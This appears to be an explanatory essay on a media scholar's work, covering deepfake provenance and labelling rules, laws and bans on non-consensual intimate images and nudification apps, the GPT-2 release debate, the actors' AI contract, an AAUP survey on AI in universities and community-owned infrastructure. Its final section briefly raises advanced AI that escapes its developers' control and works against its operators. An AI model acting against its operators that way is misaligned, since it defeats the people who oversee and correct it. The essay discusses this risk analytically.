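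Since 2 August 2026, European law has required a related measure. Deepfakes must carry a label, and AI-generated material must carry marks that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the marks. These marks identify a file as AI output, while a signed record can also help show that a recording is genuine.

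Provenance does better than detection against two of the objections. A new generator does not break a signature, so provenance systems have less need to keep up with each advance. A signed date could also expose old footage under a new caption, if the record is still attached and someone checks it. But a missing record proves very little at present, because screenshots do not preserve records, many platforms remove them when processing uploads, and people who want to deceive can choose tools that do not add them.

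If most honest recordings carried signatures, unsigned ones would start to look suspicious, and Paris's worry about power would apply again. A police department can buy cameras that sign their footage, but a bystander who has an old phone, or who removes the signature to stay anonymous, could have more trouble being believed.

The best case for provenance also rests on Paris's concerns. Officials can dismiss a bystander's video as AI-generated (the liar's dividend), and a valid signature would make that denial much harder to defend. For this to help people with little power, ordinary phones would have to sign recordings by default without revealing the owner's name. Even then, a signature would establish only where the recording came from, and doubts about whether the King tape was real were not why the Simi Valley jurors acquitted the officers.

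### Laws against the images themselves

Laws on intimate imagery can depend on whether the person consented rather than whether the image is authentic. They therefore fit this harm better than the defamation claims Paris discussed in 2019, which depend on whether an image conveys something false. Clearly labeling an image as fake could weaken a defamation claim, since viewers would know the scene never happened, but it would not mean the person had consented.

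In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers deepfakes and real photographs, and platforms must also remove copies, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advice reprinted by Hays Post (2026). If a platform fails to act, the victim can report it to the commission by following the steps in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In May 2026 the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

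The law deals with the first obstacle Paris described, because victims no longer need a lawyer to demand removal. But they still have to find the image, and people can see and save it in the meantime. Shultz and colleagues make the same criticism of the EU's rules on removal, which depend on victims' reports and set no fixed deadline. They also point out that the strictest EU duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore.

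Software can find copies of an image, and here a technical fix works alongside the law. The service StopNCII computes a hash of an image on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating platforms, which look for matches. This works whether or not the image is real, because it requires only the victim's objection and a way to recognise copies. The service can't find an image that the victim has never seen.

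The EU has also tried to stop people making the images. In July 2026 it published an amendment to the AI Act that bans AI systems which generate intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reported. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who led work on the bill, says the apps affect "overwhelmingly women" and serve to humiliate and degrade them. He was concerned with the injury to the person, as Paris was in 2019, and he did not mention deceived viewers. The EU also treats breaking the ban as more serious than failing to mark AI output. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3 per cent for failing to mark output.

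The EU's ban on AI nudifiers began to apply on 2 December 2026. That day Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports more than 38 million visits to the ten leading sites in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools.

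One day is too short to judge the ban, and a site that remains online is not necessarily breaking it. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those that companies sell without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the acceptable safeguards. The law requires safeguards, but much of the protection still comes from software. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that outsiders could not verify the sites' safeguards, so regulators will need access to the systems as well as the power to impose fines.

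Bans on tools can also be too broad. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology policy at Techdirt, condemned the apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. Removal laws carry a related risk, because a platform that is penalized for leaving an image up but not for taking down a lawful one has reason to grant doubtful requests.

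The EU ban is also too narrow because it applies only to AI systems. It would not cover whoever used ordinary photo editing to put Noelle Martin's face on pornographic pictures. The American removal rule covers images digitally altered by any means, so a victim in Martin's position could use it once she had found the pictures.

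## What has Paris said about AI companies and generative AI?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version. Paris suspected that companies were benefiting from the alarm about such systems. In July, two months before the deepfakes report, Data & Society published Paris's essay "From Panic to Profit: AI Propaganda Machines". Paris later told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review, for a February 2020 article about OpenAI, that the company had seemed to be trying to capitalise on panic about AI.

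### GPT-2 and the charge of profiting from panic

OpenAI said it was withholding the model because people might misuse it, for example to write fake news or impersonate others. It released smaller versions first, starting with one of 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. A version with 355 million followed in the spring, and one half the size of the full model in August. According to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI also published a sample of the larger models' output and a basic detector so that others could work on recognising text the models had written.

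MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI defended it as an experiment in handling high-stakes research.

GPT-2's weakness supports Paris's suspicion. MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* describes much of its output as superficially coherent nonsense, although some was remarkably realistic. OpenAI let the magazine test the tool but gave the public only a simplified version, so the claims were publicized before most researchers could check them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reports that Hao also found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private.

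None of this establishes OpenAI's motive, because a company can gain attention from a warning its staff sincerely believe. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the alarm was false or that the caution had worked.

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can predict an event correctly but get the timing wrong. Willison (2024) quotes the comparison in *GPT-2 five years later* and adds that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch now costs about $20. OpenAI was therefore right that machine-written text would become cheap, and holding back one model could only have delayed that.

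AI has improved enormously since GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a page. The best systems now write long, coherent documents, complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Poor writing is no longer a reason to dismiss machine-written propaganda. Paris's complaint about OpenAI's conduct remains more convincing. The company that warned about the model also chose who could examine it, and that choice matters more when the model is powerful.

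### War footage, private messages and libraries

Paris also continued to study how people decide what to believe. The chapter "Faking the Conflict" examined manipulated recordings in geopolitical crises. Recordings are especially hard to interpret in war, when witnesses may have fled, outside investigators may be unable to reach the place, and each government has its own reasons to call a clip genuine or fake.

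Paris and the information scholar Irene Pasquetto wrote a 2023 chapter called "Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp". WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. A false story can therefore reach a huge number of people while fact-checkers see almost none of it, and the company cannot read messages to attach warnings. Relatives and friends are left to do most of the correcting. "Burden" also appears in the titles of Paris's joint work on police data, where the burden fell on bereaved communities.

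People could get help with that work at libraries. In 2020 Paris won a $3,800 Rutgers grant for library-hosted sessions on COVID-19 misinformation, according to Paris's CV. In a 2022 article, "We Want to Do More, But…", Paris, Kathleen Carmien and Michelle Marshall examined how public libraries in New Jersey approached misinformation. A librarian can explain how to check a claim without reading anyone's private messages, which software on an encrypted service cannot do. But a librarian reaches only the people who come, and the sessions need staff and money.

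### Digital replicas and the actors' strike

In 2023 Hollywood actors bargained over digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's likeness or voice that a producer can use in new work. A digital replica is close to a deepfake and can involve the same techniques as a face swap, but it differs from false personation because the performer has agreed to it.

SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, struck for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November 2023, and its members ratified a contract on 5 December. Its AI rules centred on informed consent and pay, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. They distinguish replicas of particular actors from "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that are not recognisable as any real actor.

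| What the producer uses | Consent | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| A replica made with the actor's participation during a job | The actor must agree to a reasonably specific description of the use | In the same production, the actor's rate for the days the scenes would have taken in person |
| A replica built from existing material, without hiring the actor to make it | The actor must agree, with exceptions for uses such as satire | The actor and producer negotiate it |
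| A synthetic performer | The producer must notify the union and let it bargain | The contract sets no fixed rate |

SAG-AFTRA told its members that a studio that wants to use a replica throughout a television series must identify each episode, describe the use, and ask again if its plans change. Some members thought this was too weak. One actor told Truthdig for *SAG-AFTRA's New Contract Falls Short on AI* that young or desperate performers would feel pressure to "just check the box". Kate Bond, a strike captain, pointed out that actors could win only money if a studio used their likeness without consent, so the studio could pay and carry on. The contract also did not ban studios from training AI on performances.

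About 78 per cent of those who voted approved the deal, on a turnout of 38 per cent. Nicole Cyrille, a non-voting member of the negotiating committee, told The New Republic that social media had made the opposition seem larger than it was.

Emma May, Paris and Serita Sargent analysed the contract in *Big Data & Society* in February 2026. They compared the union's communications, official documents and news coverage, and looked at how far each reflected the "common sense" view that AI will inevitably transform work. In Rutgers University's account of the article, Paris spoke of "massive issues" around consent, pay and likeness. Paris also thought that believing the change is inevitable puts labour "in a weaker position to address AI than is necessary".

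The three researchers see the contract as a missed opportunity to build a wider coalition. They argue that talk of AI's inevitability hides the many workers across the world whose labour AI depends on and who could be the actors' allies. They want workers' collectives, linked across unions, industries and borders, to control how employers develop and use technology.

The union had a practical reason to accept that AI was coming. A studio can create a synthetic performer without any actor's cooperation, so a union that refused to discuss the technology might have ended up with no rules on it. May and colleagues acknowledge that American labour law is an obstacle because it leaves AI's status unclear. They propose defining technology more broadly as a "permissive" subject of bargaining. That would be a small gain, because employers may refuse to discuss permissive subjects. Workers would gain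 more if AI were a mandatory subject, like pay and hours, which employers must negotiate over.

### AI in universities

Paris took up similar questions as chair of a committee on AI for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Paris had already studied student privacy in online learning systems, and in 2021 co-wrote an op-ed in The Nation criticising how Canvas, a widely used course platform, handles students' data.

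The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* draws on a survey that the committee sent to 5,000 randomly chosen members in December 2024. About 500 replied within two weeks, from nearly 200 campuses. Seventy-one per cent said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI, and 85 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about how their institutions were introducing educational technology. Only 15 per cent said they had to use AI, but 81 per cent had to use systems such as Canvas or Google's software, which include predictive analytics. The committee inferred that many academics use AI without realising it. This inference relies on a broad definition of AI that covers both software that predicts which students will struggle and chatbots that write their essays, although the two raise different problems.

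The sample was random, but only about 10 per cent responded, and members who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The report acknowledges that the results may not represent the AAUP's members or academic workers in general. Some of its figures also conflict. The share who thought AI had worsened job enthusiasm is 76 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another, and the share who thought it had worsened academic freedom is 40 per cent in one place and 20 per cent in another. Support for protecting job security and wages is given as at least 95 per cent, then as 87 per cent. The broad pattern of concern is clear, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

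A later survey found similar worries. In AAC&U and Elon University's *The AI Challenge* (2026), 95 per cent of 1,057 faculty members feared that students would rely too much on AI, according to Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey*. That survey was also unscientific, and both surveys measured what academics think is happening rather than what students learn.

The AAUP committee recommended that faculty, staff and students elect a body to oversee educational technology on each campus. This body would see contracts, require an assessment before any purchase, and could get harmful contracts cancelled. People could opt out without penalty, and companies could not train AI on teaching materials without the creator's consent. *Fighting Weaponized AI in Higher Education* (2025), by committee members Paris and Weinberg, describes organising academics to "claim power over technology". It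 also reports that the AAUP had endorsed the People's AI Action Plan, which calls for public oversight, in response to the Trump administration's plan.

One recommendation would ban any technology that threatens the economic security of faculty. Teachers and students could disagree about this, because the ban would rule out a cheap tutoring system that might help students but reduce the number of teaching jobs.

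The report also asserts that technological interventions do not improve outcomes for students, faculty or research. It cites two articles for this, one on privacy and one on informed consent, both by members of the committee. Controlled trials contradict a claim this general. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in a well-taught class, and in less time.

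The result can reverse depending on how the tool works. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse once it was taken away than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints teachers had helped to write largely avoided this harm. The two trials are evidence against the committee's pessimism about technology, but they support giving teachers a say in it, because teachers helped to make the successful tutors useful.

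When the report came out in 2025, Paris said that AI in higher education was "barely even functional" and that technology companies saw the sector as "a cash cow to exploit" (quoted in *Faculty Demand Voice in AI Decisions*, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education). The first claim was already wrong about AI in general, though it may have been fair to some products that universities had bought. In the committee's survey, 91 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about preventing academic dishonesty, a worry that makes sense only if AI can do students' assignments. One respondent worried less about dishonesty than about students' "failure to learn", which gets worse as AI improves.

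### Radical Infrastructure

Paris's widest argument about control is in *Radical Infrastructure* (2026), a book based on more than eight years of research into how people might rebuild the internet. Engineers describe the internet as a stack of layers, with cables at the bottom, rules for moving data above them, and applications such as Facebook at the top. In an interview with MediaWell, Paris said that the problems people notice in applications result from decisions about the lower layers, including who owns the cables and land.

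Paris grew up in rural Missouri and, at ten, went with a grandmother to meetings of the local telephone cooperative. The cooperative later laid fibre to the high school so students could take college courses by video. MediaWell's interview describes private equity firms buying up the infrastructure around such cooperatives. In Kentucky, cryptocurrency miners have driven up the price of energy, and elsewhere companies such as Comcast have sued and campaigned against towns that tried to set up their own networks.

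Paris judges whether a project serves people by looking at who makes the decisions and who benefits, and questions the assumption that technology should always grow. An earlier article with Corinne Cath and Sarah Myers West, also called "Radical Infrastructure", urged engineers to build around "cooperativity, not connectivity", according to a summary by Paris and colleagues. Paris has since welcomed local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, as evidence that people of different politics will unite when their electricity bills rise.

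Ownership explains some harms better than others. A cooperative can keep prices down and refuse to sell its members' data, and residents have good reason to ask who pays for a data centre's power. But a fake nude would spread as easily over a cooperative's cables as over Comcast's. Small-scale ownership is also hard to apply to the strongest AI, which takes enormous amounts of money and computing power to train. A cooperative could run a model that a company had released for download, but would still depend on that company for the next one.

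### Control over more capable AI

Better AI makes Paris's concern about power more urgent, but it may also make strikes a weaker remedy. The actors' strike hurt the studios because they could not film without actors. As synthetic performers become more convincing, a strike will cost studios less, and the same is true in any job that AI can do. Unions would then need laws to give them the influence they now get by striking.

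Some researchers also worry about AI that nobody controls. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned that developers do not know how to make advanced systems reliably pursue intended goals, and could lose control of them. Changing who owns a system would not solve that technical problem, because a system that works against its operators would be as dangerous to a cooperative as to a corporation.

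Ownership could still affect how likely such a system is to exist. A company racing its competitors has reasons to release a model before its staff understand it, and workers or residents with a real veto could delay the release. But their veto would cover only their own workplace or town, and a competitor elsewhere could go ahead unless national or international rules also applied to it.
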